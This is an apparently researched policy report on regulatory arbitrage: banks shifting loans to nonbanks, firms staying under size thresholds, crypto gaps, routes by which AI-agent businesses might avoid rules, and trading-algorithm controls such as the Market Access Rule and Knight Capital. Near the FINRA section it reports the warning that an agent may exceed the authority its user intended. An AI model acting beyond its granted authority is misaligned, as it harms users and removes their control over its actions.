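The 60% figure depends on the model's assumptions about how borrowers choose a lender, so it is less certain than the finding that banks retreated where their burden grew. It also concerns burdens that only banks faced. American mortgage lenders must give borrowers the same federal disclosures whether or not they are banks, so a bank could not avoid that duty by giving up its licence.

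### Company loans and scarce capital

*The Rise of Shadow Banking* (Irani, Iyer and colleagues, 2021) examines federal regulators' confidential and unusually detailed records of who held large American corporate loans from 1993 to 2014. Several lenders usually share such a loan, and each can later sell its part.

A bank must hold capital in proportion to its loans, and riskier loans count for more. Suppose a bank has £8 million of capital and £100 million of loans that all count in full, so its capital ratio is 8%. If it sells £20 million of loans for cash, the ratio rises to 10% without the bank raising any capital. A bank that is short of capital therefore has a reason to sell loans, and the buyer may be an investment fund that the capital rule does not cover.

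Weak banks might also sell more because they made worse loans. Irani and colleagues therefore compared banks that held parts of the same loan in the same year. The bank with less capital was more likely to sell, by about 0.16 percentage points for each percentage point of difference in the capital ratio. For loans that examiners had marked as troubled, which tend to tie up more capital, the effect was about 0.5 points.

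Those effects are small for a single bank's decision, but they show up in who funds a loan. When the banks behind a loan had one standard deviation (a measure of how much banks typically differ) less capital, the nonbank share was 3.25 percentage points higher, an increase of roughly a seventh on the average of about 23%.

A natural experiment supports the finding. In 2012, American regulators proposed their version of the Basel III international capital standards. Unexpected details in the proposal left some banks short of capital for reasons unrelated to their corporate lending. Those banks sold loans to improve their capital ratios, and nonbanks bought them.

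The shift to nonbanks mattered when markets fell, because nonbanks have no insured deposits and may be unable to borrow from the central bank in a panic. During the 2008 crisis, companies were less likely to get their loans renewed if nonbanks had funded a larger share of those loans. The prices of these loans also fell further, especially where the nonbanks relied on money that investors could withdraw quickly. Irani and colleagues do not conclude that the shift was harmful overall, because nonbanks may have brought benefits that the study didn't measure.

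Irani and colleagues cite research by Kim, Plosser and Santos, who found that nonbanks took over lending after supervisors pressed banks to tighten their standards. The nonbanks may have borrowed the money from banks, so some of the risk may have stayed with the banks.

### Banks that stay just under the line

If a rule starts at a certain size, a firm can avoid it by staying below that size. The Dodd-Frank Act placed extra requirements on American banks with more than $10 billion in assets, including annual stress tests and a cap on debit card fees. Further requirements began at $50 billion.

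*Watch what they do, not what they say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2021) found unusually many banks just below both thresholds after the Act. It found no such cluster in earlier years, or at $20 billion and $40 billion, where no new rule began, so a preference for round numbers doesn't explain the clustering.

Liberty Street Economics (2016), the New York Fed's research blog, tracked banks with $9 billion to $10 billion in assets, counting each bank once for every quarter it was in this range. Before the Dodd–Frank Act, the bank moved above $10 billion and stayed there for a year in 25 of 167 cases (15%). Afterwards, this happened in 16 of 217 cases (7%). *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds* (Bouwman, Hu and Johnson, 2018) likewise found that banks just below the thresholds increased their assets and loans more slowly.

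Alvero and colleagues used the size of the clusters to estimate what the rules cost, since a bank that gives up profitable growth to avoid a rule presumably expects the rule to cost more than the growth is worth. They estimated the cost for a $50 billion bank at $4.16 million a year, or about 0.5% of its profits. Banks' own estimates were usually much higher. This modest cost was enough to stop some banks near a threshold from growing, but in the model a bank far above the threshold doesn't shrink to avoid the rules, because it would lose more in profits than it saved in regulatory costs.

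In 2019, regulators replaced the $50 billion size threshold for large-bank rules with thresholds at $100 billion and $250 billion, which provides a further test. The Cleveland Fed's *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks* (2026) compares the years before and after the change.

| Assets | What the 2019 reform did | What banks did afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | Removed the line | Clustered less; upward crossings roughly doubled |
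| $100 billion | Added a line that brings new kinds of requirement | Clustered clearly below it |
| $250 billion | Added a line that mostly tightens existing requirements | Clustered below it, but less strongly |

This pattern is hard to explain without the rules, since the cluster weakened where the threshold was removed and new clusters formed where thresholds were added. But the thresholds did not stop banks from growing, as five crossed $100 billion after the reform, compared with four before it. The weaker effect at $250 billion suggests that a legislature can reduce avoidance by adding duties gradually instead of all at once.

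### When the rule follows the activity

Activity rules also have gaps. The CARD Act, a 2009 American law, restricted how credit card issuers could manage the risk that customers wouldn't pay. Elliehausen and Hannon, cited by Irani and colleagues, found that some people then replaced bank credit cards with loans from consumer finance companies. These borrowers moved from the product the law covered to a similar one, as the IMF's grid would predict. But they also moved from banks to another kind of lender, so this isn't a clean test of activity rules alone.

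Crypto is a much larger example. In July 2023, the Financial Stability Board (FSB) published a global framework for crypto based on "same activity, same risk, same regulation". The framework is a set of recommendations that each country has to turn into its own rules. FSB (2025) reviewed how far its members and some volunteers had got by August 2025. It treated other crypto activities separately from stablecoins, which are crypto-assets designed to keep a steady value against something like the dollar.

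| Progress by August 2025 | Jurisdictions: crypto activities | Jurisdictions: global stablecoins |
|---|---|---|
| Final framework | 11 | 5 |
| Framework proposed | 4 | 4 |
| Plans under public discussion | 4 | 6 |
| Partial rules only | 3 | 3 |
| No framework | 6 | 11 |

The last row needs careful reading because it includes China and Saudi Arabia, which prohibit crypto activities. A firm looking for light rules would not move to either country.

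Many jurisdictions also did not fully regulate riskier activities such as borrowing, lending and trading with borrowed money. A company licensed to exchange crypto could therefore also offer loans that the rules of its licence didn't cover. Countries define crypto-assets differently, and secrecy or privacy laws can stop their regulators from sharing information about the same company.

The FSB warned that uneven adoption "creates opportunities for regulatory arbitrage". It was still warning of this in its annual report in March 2026, according to Regulation Asia's *Financial Stability Board* news page. The peer review assessed how far countries had progressed with their rules, not how well the rules worked. It is good evidence that an activity rule can have gaps at national borders and in its list of activities, but it doesn't show how much business takes advantage of them.

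The evidence may make entity rules look worse than they are, because activity that moves to escape bank rules is easier to count. Researchers have a register of bank loans and quarterly figures for banks' size, but the FSB found that many countries still lack full reporting by crypto firms.

### How an agent business could avoid a rule

Agent companies can come under lighter rules in several ways. Some companies already use such arrangements, but they may have chosen them for convenience or cost, so this doesn't prove that they are avoiding regulation.

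| Route | Evidence from finance | Evidence from AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Call the product information | Not measured in the studies above | Companies draw this distinction; a change made to avoid a rule is only predicted |
| Split the work among companies | Banks sell loans to nonbanks after making them | The split exists; its use to avoid rules is only predicted |
| Make the user the formal operator | Not measured in the studies above | Observed in a broker's statements about its customers |
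| Move abroad | The FSB warns of it in crypto, without counting moves | Predicted |
| Stay under a threshold | Measured at banks | Predicted |

#### Calling it information

Robinhood does not regard hosting customers' agents as financial advice, and UK firms complain that unregulated chatbots can give personal answers that the firms themselves cannot. These examples show that whether a service is labelled financial advice matters commercially, but they don't show a company rewriting a product description to escape a rule.

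American law on bank deposits shows how a general-purpose product might avoid a rule that applies to a specialised one. The law restricts weakly capitalised banks from accepting deposits through deposit brokers, who are in the business of placing other people's money with banks, partly because the money tends to leave quickly for a better rate. But it excludes an agent whose "primary purpose" is something other than placing money with banks. An app that only moves savings to the highest rate might therefore count as a deposit broker, while an assistant that does the same but also books flights and answers email might not.

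In the UK, the FCA has already ruled out companies getting lighter rules by calling themselves technology providers. But a company can still seek lighter rules by changing what the agent does, for example by having it list three loans and wait for the user to pick one.

#### Making the customer responsible

The clearest direct evidence is Robinhood's position that customers alone are responsible for the agents they connect. Sophie Gerber, who runs a company that handles brokers' regulatory reporting, took the same view, telling Adoni that a trader who gives an agent permission is responsible "as though you did it yourself". She thought existing contract terms made it very unlikely that a customer could get an agent's trades invalidated.

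These are the views of a company and an industry adviser, and no court has tested them in a case about an agent. Christiana Aristidou, a lawyer whom Adoni also interviewed, expects responsibility to fall on whoever has control and can prevent harm. In her view, a broker that fails to watch for market abuse cannot excuse itself by blaming the AI.

Robinhood lets customers limit how much money an agent can access and disconnect it quickly. The company can also disable agents itself, and its support staff can compare what a customer asked for with what the agent did. In a dispute, Robinhood could therefore have better records than the customer it holds responsible.

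A term like this can determine whether the broker or the customer bears a loss. Even with such a term, Robinhood is still a licensed broker and must follow the rules for brokers. The term would matter more if an unlicensed company supplied the agent. A regulator might then find that the company denies providing a financial service, while the customer is only managing her own money and isn't running a business.

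#### Moving abroad

An agent needs no branch or local staff, so its supplier could serve British customers from a country with no relevant rules. This is most likely to begin in crypto, where an agent can hold its own wallet and trade without a bank account. Fodouop and Ndiaye (2025), in *The AI Agent Revolution in Crypto*, warned that such agents would make it harder to find out who is accountable. An agent can create other agents, so an investigator might have to trace a long chain of agents before reaching a person.

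Fodouop and Ndiaye describe agents that were already managing money, including one that ran an investment fund. Holders of the fund's tokens could suggest investments, but the agent made the decisions. This shows that an agent can do something like fund management in a lightly regulated market, but not that the business would otherwise have been in a regulated one. Fodouop and Ndiaye wanted regulators to start by building the ability to identify agents and the people who deploy them, which would also let regulators see whether any had moved.

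#### Staying under a spending threshold

The bank studies suggest that companies planning to spend slightly more than the $1 billion threshold in Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law would cut their research budgets to avoid it. Suppose the law's duties cost $5 million a year, and each dollar of research brings in ten cents of profit. A company planning to spend $1.02 billion could cut $20 million, lose $2 million in profit and save the $5 million. A company planning to spend $1.05 billion would break even by cutting $50 million, and one planning to spend $3 billion would obey the law.

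On these figures, the threshold would miss only companies close to it, which seems tolerable if the aim is to cover the leaders. Companies could also try to move costs into another year or classify them as something other than research. The sample law would limit shifting between years by counting both last year's spending and this year's plans. No study has yet found an AI company keeping its spending down to stay under the threshold.

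### Splitting the savings agent among three companies

Splitting the work among companies is the hardest route to judge because it is also a normal way to build software. Adoni describes a plug-in from the broker ThinkMarkets that lets Claude, Gemini or ChatGPT operate a customer's trading account. MetaQuotes and Spotware, which supply much of the software that retail brokers use, offer their own versions. One company's model can therefore choose a trade that another company's software passes on and a broker carries out. Nothing in Adoni's account suggests that the companies did this to avoid rules, and a broker has an obvious reason to connect to an existing model instead of training one.

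The savings agent could be split in the same way. Suppose a search company lists loan prices, an assistant company reads the customer's accounts and picks a loan, and a connection company sends the application to the lender. The customer is £200 short for the rent but has £1,000 in a savings account. The assistant can see both accounts but still picks a loan, and the connection company applies for it.

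All three companies can play down their part. The search company published prices and knew nothing about the customer. The assistant company gave an opinion and never contacted a lender. The connection company sent a form and never saw the savings. Whether a rule covers the mistake depends heavily on how legislators word it.

| Possible rule | Who must obey it | Would it catch the pointless loan? |
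|---|---|---|
| Anyone who submits a loan application must check that the customer needs the loan | Connection company | Only if it can get the savings balance from the assistant company |
| Anyone who recommends, introduces or applies for a loan must make that check | Assistant and connection companies, perhaps the search company | Yes |
| Lenders must check that the borrower can afford the loan | Lender | Probably not, because she can afford it |
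| Companies above a revenue threshold must manage catastrophic risks | Any of the companies that is big enough | No |
| Developers of models above a compute threshold must test for dangerous abilities | Developer of the assistant's model | No |
| Whoever accepts the customer's goal must answer for the whole chain | Assistant company | Yes |

A narrow activity rule is the easiest to defeat, because it puts the duty on the connection company, which lacks the information. The connection company could refuse to send an application unless the assistant company confirmed that it had checked the customer's savings. But if the law doesn't require this confirmation, a competitor could attract business by not asking for it.

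The broader activity rule works, but it puts some burden on people who do nothing wrong. It would also cover a newspaper that prints a table of cheap loans, because the table helps readers find one, and few people would want the newspaper to check readers' bank balances. Legislators could exempt general price lists but include any company that a lender pays for each borrower it refers.

The two rules with size or compute thresholds wouldn't cover the loan even without the split, because they impose no duties about loans. A legislature could add such a duty, but businesses could then avoid it by splitting up. If the threshold were $500 million in revenue, a business with $600 million could become three companies with $200 million each. California's SB 53 counts the revenue of affiliated companies together, so creating three subsidiaries wouldn't work, but three independently owned companies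 that connect their products would each still be below the threshold.

Making one company responsible for the whole chain seems the best remedy, and it resembles Britain's approach to self-driving cars. The assistant company is a sensible choice because it took the customer's instruction and saw both accounts. It could then demand the records it needs from the other two companies. The rule fails if the customer downloads a free model and connects the pieces herself, because no company has accepted her goal. In that case, splitting the work has the same effect as making the user the operator.

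### How far the banking results carry over

The bank studies show that firms respond to differences in rules even when the savings are modest, so it would be unwise to assume that agent companies won't. But the percentages above can't be used to forecast how strongly agent companies would respond.

A mortgage company needs money to lend, staff to check applications and investors to buy the loans. An agent company may need little more than access to a model and a connection to a lender, so it could move much faster and more cheaply. But bank loans could move because there were willing buyers. An agent that handles money needs a bank, broker or lender to carry out the transaction, and those firms can refuse. Customers may also prefer a supplier they recognise. Some of these differences make moving easier and others make it harder, and the finance studies can't show which matter more.

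The studies also do not show whether activity rules would be harder to avoid than rules on institutions. Buchak et al. and Irani et al. measured movement away from rules on banks, but did not compare it with what would have happened under an equally strict activity rule in the same market.

The threshold method is also hard to apply to frontier AI, because so few companies build frontier models. The Cleveland Fed did not analyse the $700 billion asset threshold because only six banks were anywhere near it in the last four years of the data. Similarly, if one AI company kept its spending just below a threshold, it would be hard to tell whether it was avoiding the rules or was there by coincidence.

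### What could be measured from January 2027

Rules on ordinary uses of AI cover many more companies. When the California and Colorado rules on automated decisions start in January, only California's will have a revenue threshold. Researchers could look for a new cluster of California businesses just below that threshold (about $28 million a year) and check whether one also appears in Colorado. They would need to exclude businesses that California covers because of the data they handle or sell. These rules mainly cover software that judges people, so the result would be only indirect evidence about agents that act on people's behalf.

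Direct evidence would have to come from the firms that carry out agents' instructions. Lenders and brokers could record whether an agent sent each application or order, which company supplied the agent, whether that company was licensed, and in which country it was based. Robinhood's description of its support service suggests that some of this information already exists. Regulators would need at least a year of records from before a new rule, and similar records from a country that didn't change its rules. The use of agents is growing so quickly that a before-and-after comparison alone would mislead.

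Regulators could use records of this kind to tell whether activity had moved or stopped. Suppose that, after allowing for growth, a new rule led licensed agents to arrange 10,000 fewer loans a month. If unlicensed or foreign agents arranged 9,000 more, most of the business would have moved and the rule would have protected few people. If they arranged only 1,000 more, most of the other loans would either not have been made or have gone to people applying for themselves. Regulators would then have to find out whether the people who went without loans had needed the money.

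## What rules for trading algorithms show

The brokers and lenders that could record what AI agents do could also refuse to carry out the agents' instructions. American stock-market regulators have relied on brokers to do this since 2011, because software was already sending orders faster than anyone could check them. Trading algorithms are much narrower than AI agents, since they only follow a strategy that a firm has programmed. But they act by themselves with real money, and regulators have tried putting duties on the broker, the trading firm, the exchange and even the programmer.

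### Checks at the broker's gate

Exchanges accept orders only from their members and from people who trade through a member, usually a broker. By 2010, many American brokers let customers send orders under the broker's own identifier. Some of these orders went straight to the exchange without passing through the broker's systems. Traders called this "naked" access if nobody checked the orders on the way. The broker was legally responsible for every trade but might not know about it until afterwards. Some brokers took their customers' word that suitable controls were in place.

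The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) illustrates the danger with an algorithm that could place 1,000 orders a second. If it malfunctioned unnoticed for two minutes, repeatedly ordering 300 shares at $20 each, it would send 120,000 orders worth $720 million. In May of that year, American share prices had fallen by more than 5% in a few minutes and then recovered, which showed how quickly a shock could spread.

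The SEC, which regulates American securities markets, responded with the Market Access Rule. A broker with access to an exchange must check each order before it goes out, and block it if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit or looks like a mistake. The broker must keep these checks under its direct control, and can hand some of them only to a customer that is also a registered broker and is better placed to carry them out. The broker must review its controls every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

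The duty is the same whether the order comes from a hedge fund's algorithm, the broker's own software or a person who has typed an extra zero. The SEC therefore didn't have to define an algorithm or decide who was operating it, and a broker can compare an order with a limit without knowing the strategy behind it. This avoids most of the difficulty the FCA has in classifying conversations with chatbots. The SEC also expected that having one standard for all exchanges would reduce regulatory arbitrage.

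### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a broker whose trading, for itself and its customers, made up about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. Its SMARS router split large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent them to the market. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the router's failure back nine years.

In 2003, Knight stopped using Power Peg, a function in the router, but left the code on its servers. While Power Peg was in use, a counter stopped it from sending more child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

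In July 2012, Knight prepared the router for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed the omission.

From about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but on the eighth the flag started Power Peg. Power Peg no longer had a working counter, so it kept sending child orders for parent orders that it had already filled.

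Knight's staff tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which made those servers start running Power Peg too.

In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades involving 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and owed about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others. It eventually lost more than $460 million. The trades also helped some other investors and hurt others. In 37 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10%.

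#### What the rule did not prevent

The Market Access Rule had applied to Knight for about a year by then. Knight's compliance department had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they satisfied the rule. According to the SEC, the review mostly listed Knight's existing controls and confirmed that they worked. It did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

Knight ran most of its checks for mistaken orders before orders reached the router, so those checks could not catch an error inside it. Knight had no check comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it. The unwanted shares built up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop trading. At the average rate that morning, the router would have exceeded that limit in about a second. The firm's main monitoring tool relied on people watching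 a screen that didn't display the limits.

The Knight case is therefore weak evidence against gateways, because the firm had not built the one the rule required. It is much stronger evidence against trusting a firm's own assessment that it complies. The case also exposes a weakness in the rule's design, which makes the broker protect the market from its customers' software. At Knight, the broker's own software was at fault, and nobody further along was responsible for checking the broker.

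In October 2013, Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings, and the SEC described the case as its first under the rule. The penalty was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost. It probably served mainly to show other brokers in detail what the SEC expected. Without the rule, the SEC would have found it harder to punish a firm mainly for poor engineering.

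### Limits too high to stop anything

A broker can also nominally comply by setting a limit so high that no order will reach it. Merrill Lynch allowed orders of up to 5 million shares in a stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day, so a single order could be 63 times a normal day's trading. According to the SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016), orders that passed through such limits disrupted the market at least 15 times between late 2012 and mid-2014. Two stocks briefly fell by 99%. After the investigation began, Merrill cut some limits from 25 million shares to 50,000. It paid $12.5 million, the largest penalty under the rule at the time.

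The SEC (2015) announced a $7 million penalty against Goldman Sachs after new software sent about 16,000 mispriced options orders to exchanges in less than an hour. The SEC also penalised Latour Trading and Morgan Stanley.

The most relevant case for AI agents is Wedbush Securities, a Los Angeles broker. It gave market access, without adequate controls, to firms that included thousands of overseas traders whom the SEC (2014) called "essentially anonymous." Wedbush admitted wrongdoing and paid $2.44 million. FINRA, which oversees American brokers under the SEC's supervision, also brought a complaint against the broker, describing it as one of the industry's largest providers of market access. The authorities could act against Wedbush without identifying the traders or reaching them abroad. A regulator could act in the same way against a broker that accepts orders from thousands of AI agents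 without knowing who runs them.

Brokers still get the controls wrong. FX News Group's *Nasdaq Texas fines TD Securities (USA) LLC for alleged rule violations* reported an $85,000 fine for failures that lasted from November 2021 to April 2026. Cowen & Company, which merged into TD Securities in December 2024, had not applied one of its price checks to orders that clients amended electronically. Traders could also override some blocks, and TD Securities had no system to record and review the overrides, according to FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles Nasdaq Texas Charges for Market-Access Control Failures*.

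These cases show that regulators can enforce a gateway rule. We can't tell from them how many accidents the rule has prevented, because the press rarely reports orders that brokers block. Measuring that would require brokers' records of blocked orders and an estimate of the damage each order would have done.

### Registering the trading firm

In December 2015 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, proposed a more ambitious design called Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT). It would have put duties on the firms that run the algorithms as well as on brokers and exchanges.

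Some of those firms traded only their own money and had never had to register. Under the first version, such a firm would have had to register if it used algorithms and sent its orders directly to a futures exchange. The new rules would also have covered firms already registered for other reasons if they traded by algorithm. All of these firms would have had to test and monitor their systems and put limits on their orders.

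The CFTC expected this to cover at most 420 firms. Others thought the number would be far higher, because direct access was common and the definition of algorithmic trading included software that merely routes orders. One trade association calculated that if only half of the registered fund operators and trading advisers used such software, those firms alone would number at least 1,270.

In November 2016 the CFTC added a volume threshold to its proposed rule. The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading* (2016) would cover a firm only if it traded an average of at least 20,000 contracts a day over six months. The threshold reduced the estimated number of covered firms to about 120, of which about 50 would be newly registered, according to Mondaq's *CFTC Revises Reg AT Proposal*.

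Commenters on this threshold objected that any number would be arbitrary, that a small firm's faulty algorithm could still disrupt a market, and that firms would adjust their trading to stay below the limit. The CFTC responded to the last objection by counting the trades of affiliated companies together and forbidding firms to split their trading to avoid the rule. People now make the same three objections to thresholds for AI companies.

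The proposed rule had a better answer to the objection about small firms. A firm trading 19,000 contracts a day would have fallen below the threshold for registering and meeting standards for building and testing software, but its broker would still have had to check its electronic orders before they reached the exchange. A law on AI agents could similarly place heavier duties on large suppliers and require a basic check at the bank or broker for everyone.

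#### The fight over source code

Regulation AT's provisions on source code caused the most anger. The first version would have required firms to keep their trading code and let the CFTC inspect it without a subpoena, under its ordinary rules on business records. A trading firm's code may be its most valuable secret, and firms feared leaks and theft.

The CFTC replied that it had never meant to collect everyone's code. In 2016 it proposed that officials could see code only with a subpoena or a special request approved by the commissioners. This did not satisfy the critics. One, quoted by the futures industry's trade association, FIA (2016), wanted a guarantee that officials would read code only on the owner's premises or on computers with no internet connection.

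Some commenters doubted that code would help much, and thought logs of what a system had done would be more useful for understanding its behaviour. This applies even more strongly to AI agents, because nobody can yet read a language model's billions of numerical settings and find the reason it chose a particular loan, whereas an investigator could read the code of Knight's router and find the missing counter.

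Trading firms also often rent software from other companies, so they may be unable to see the code or test it fully. The CFTC proposed letting these firms rely on their suppliers' certificates, but a CFTC commissioner called the process for such firms "unworkable" in a statement. Deployers of AI agents depend on model developers in much the same way.

### Principles for exchanges

The CFTC withdrew Regulation AT in June 2020 by three votes to two, before it took effect. In *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020), the majority rejected the idea of registering firms that neither hold customers' money nor trade on their behalf. It also rejected detailed lists of required controls and access to source code without a subpoena.

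Heath Tarbert, who had argued at FSOC for regulating activities before firms, was the CFTC's chairman by then. He said that Regulation AT wrongly assumed automated trading was riskier than other electronic trading, and would have fixed in place a list of controls drawn up in 2015. He proposed replacing it with three principles, which would require exchanges to have rules to prevent, detect and reduce disruptions from electronic trading, to put all electronic orders through pre-trade risk controls, and to tell the CFTC about any significant disruption. The commissioners adopted the final version on 8 December 2020 (Rosen 2020, *CFTC approves electronic trading and bankruptcy rulemakings in year's final open meeting*).

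The FIA's *CFTC withdraws Reg AT, advances supplemental electronic trading proposal* (2020) says the principles drew on extensive discussions with FIA members and others in the market. The principles required little that was new. Brian Quintenz, a commissioner who supported them, said they "merely" put existing practice into law, because exchanges and trading firms already had good reasons of their own to prevent accidents.

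Rostin Behnam, who voted against the principles, agreed that they would require nothing new of exchanges and thought this was the problem. They were three sentences long and didn't define a disruption. He pointed to the autumn of 2019, when the volume of data from trading in one interest-rate future reportedly rose tenfold. The exchange raised its penalties and began to disconnect repeat offenders only afterwards. Behnam thought that requiring limits on messages in advance could well have prevented the surge.

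Quintenz's argument about incentives is hard to reconcile with Knight, which had a strong financial incentive to check its eighth server but didn't, and lost $460 million. Tarbert had a stronger case for choosing exchanges, because an exchange sees every order in its own market and can change its controls quickly, while the CFTC takes years to change a rule. Regulation AT spent four and a half years as a proposal.

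### Europe licenses the firms

Germany's High-Frequency Trading Act, which took effect in May 2013, required firms that used very fast algorithms on German markets to hold a financial licence, even if they had no customers and traded only their own money. The CFTC's majority later refused to impose a similar requirement. The German act also required firms to label orders generated by algorithms, so that supervisors could find them, and required exchanges to limit the number of orders a firm sent for each trade it completed.

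The EU adopted a similar approach in MiFID II, which has applied since January 2018. A firm is trading algorithmically if a computer decides details such as the timing, price or size of an order with little or no human involvement. The firm must test its algorithms, monitor them, set limits, tell its regulator that it uses them and be able to cancel all its outstanding orders at once. Brokers that let clients trade directly must control the clients' orders, and exchanges must have their own safeguards. The EU rules therefore include all three layers that the CFTC first proposed and then abandoned.

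MiFID II's definition of algorithmic trading excludes software that only chooses where to send an order. The CFTC included such routers because it had seen no persuasive evidence that they were safer. A router that also splits orders, as Knight's did, decides their size and timing, so it would probably meet the MiFID II definition too.

A firm can meet part of the European test for high-frequency trading if its software sends an average of at least two messages a second in one financial instrument, or four a second across a trading venue. This is the closest rule in force to Osogami's idea of regulating agents by counting their actions. It works because the messages are fairly uniform and all reach an exchange, which can count them. An AI agent's actions are less uniform, and they don't all reach a body that can count them.

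It is difficult to tell whether licensing improved European markets. Tarbert cited research that found electronic trading had narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices and made it easier to trade, but that research did not cover the rules on electronic trading. Germany introduced licences, labels and limits on orders at about the same time, so simply comparing prices before and after could not separate their effects. Counting the firms that left German exchanges would also be misleading, because a firm could keep trading the same German shares in London.

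### Registering the people who design the software

FINRA regulates a different group, the people in charge of developing the algorithm. Since January 2017, a member broker's employee who is primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly changing a trading algorithm has had to register as a securities trader, which involves passing an exam. The person who supervises that work day to day must register too. FINRA wants someone who knows the trading rules to be involved when the firm builds the software. A junior programmer who writes code to somebody else's design doesn't have to register.

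The duty depends on the person's job at a member firm, so it doesn't apply to an engineer at an AI company whose model a customer later uses to trade. Even at a broker, it would be hard to identify the designer of a trading agent that runs on a rented language model. A broker's employee may have written only a page of instructions, while the AI company's staff shaped most of the agent's behaviour without knowing it would trade.

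Knight's failure in 2012 is a useful test of all these rules, though most of them did not yet exist or did not apply to American shares.

| Who has the duty | Main duty | Would it have helped at Knight, if obeyed? |
|---|---|---|
| Broker (Market Access Rule) | Block orders over preset limits | Yes, probably within seconds |
| Trading firm (Regulation AT, MiFID II) | Test and monitor algorithms | Probably, since a test could have found the missing counter |
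| Exchange (CFTC principles) | Control all electronic orders | Partly, though each exchange saw only its own share |
| Designer (FINRA registration) | Know the trading rules | Probably not, since the immediate mistake was in copying the code |

FINRA has not written separate rules for AI agents. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Ruppert, its chief regulatory operations officer, describes what member firms have told FINRA about the agents they are starting to explore, including some that devise and carry out trading strategies. He warns that an agent may exceed the authority its user meant to give it, and that an investigator may be unable to reconstruct an agent's long chain of reasoning. FINRA regards its rules as technology-neutral, so a broker that uses an agent has the same duties as before.

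### Which agent activities have a gateway

The Market Access Rule works as well as it does because of how stock markets are built. An algorithm can't trade on an exchange without a broker, brokers are licensed, and a broker can stop an order before it reaches the exchange. This arrangement existed before the SEC wrote the rule. A legislature that wants to control AI agents in the same way needs to find a similar bottleneck for each activity.

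A customer who runs a trading agent at home still needs a broker to buy shares, so a rule that applies to brokers as the gateway to the market can cover home users, whom rules on businesses and rules on large companies both miss. Debevoise's *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025), a law firm's guide, warns that the developer or operator of an agent that places trades for other people could also count as a broker under US law, depending on what the agent does.

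Card payments have a good gateway too, because a few networks connect almost all shops and banks. Freshfields' *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026) describes card networks that replace the customer's card number with a token made for one agent, and the customer can set spending limits on that token. Some payment platforms admit only registered agents, which is a private version of the register that Hadfield proposes. Other providers offer a prepaid wallet, so the agent can't spend more than the customer has put in.

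Payment firms still have to adapt their checks. Under UK and EU rules, a customer who starts an electronic payment usually has to prove who they are with two separate factors, such as a PIN and a fingerprint, and the rules don't explicitly provide for an agent doing this. Fraud software often treats a burst of rapid payments as a sign of theft, but an agent booking a family holiday might make one legitimately. Freshfields notes that, in some cases, protecting customers could mean restricting agents' access altogether. This would reduce the firm's risk but disadvantage customers whose agents work well.

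It is also unsettled who pays when an agent exceeds its limit. Freshfields suggests that regulators might copy the UK scheme for customers tricked into paying fraudsters. The customer's payment firm refunds up to £85,000 in most cases and splits the cost equally with the firm that received the money. A rule like this would give both firms a strong reason to check agents carefully.

Other activities have a weaker gateway or none.

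| What the agent does | Who could block it | What that firm would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Buys shares | Broker | Whether the shares suit the customer |
| Pays by card | Card network or bank | Whether the purchase is worth the money |
| Applies for a loan | Each lender | Savings held elsewhere, and applications made to other lenders the same day |
| Requests a prescription | Pharmacy | Symptoms the patient never mentioned |
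| Trades crypto from its own wallet | Often nobody, until it converts the crypto into ordinary money | Most of what happened before then |
| Recommends a fund | Nobody | Everything |

Even a strong gateway mostly limits the size of a mistake. If a customer caps her agent's card at £300 a week, a £290 payment for a useless gadget will still go through. A broker that blocks an order for 5 million shares will accept one for 50 shares in an unsuitable fund. The savings agent's pointless £200 loan would also get through.

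Each firm also sees only its own part of the customer's business. An agent with access to five cards, each capped at £300, can spend £1,500 without any bank seeing a breach. Checking orders one at a time would not reveal that thousands of customers' agents were selling at once, though a large broker or the exchange might notice.

Advice is the hardest case because the agent doesn't have to make any transaction. It can persuade someone to put her whole pension into one company's shares. If she then places the order herself, her broker would see only an ordinary customer trade.

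## What happened when authorities acted against software doing regulated work

If no bank or broker can block an agent, the authorities have to act after the harm, and they need a person or company to act against. Since 2022, American agencies and businesses have brought a handful of cases over software that ran a trading platform, wrote legal documents, told users it was a psychiatrist or did somebody's shopping. In these cases, it was fairly clear what the software did, but harder to determine who legally counted as having done it.

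### A trading platform with no company

From 2019 to 2021 the company bZeroX ran trading software on Ethereum, a public blockchain, according to Hunton's *CFTC Wins Default Judgment Against Ooki DAO*. Customers could use it to bet on crypto prices with borrowed money. A business that offers such trades to the American public must register with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), and bZeroX had not. In 2021 it handed control to a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a group whose members run a project by voting with digital tokens. The group, later renamed Ooki DAO, had no directors or office.

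The CFTC alleged that the founders had promoted the transfer as a way to make the business enforcement-proof. In September 2022 the agency settled with bZeroX and its two founders for $250,000 and sued the DAO. The DAO had no address for court papers, so the agency submitted them through the help chat box on Ooki's website and posted a notice in its online forum. Crypto groups objected that this wasn't proper service. The judge accepted the service after the CFTC also served the two founders, who had held tokens.

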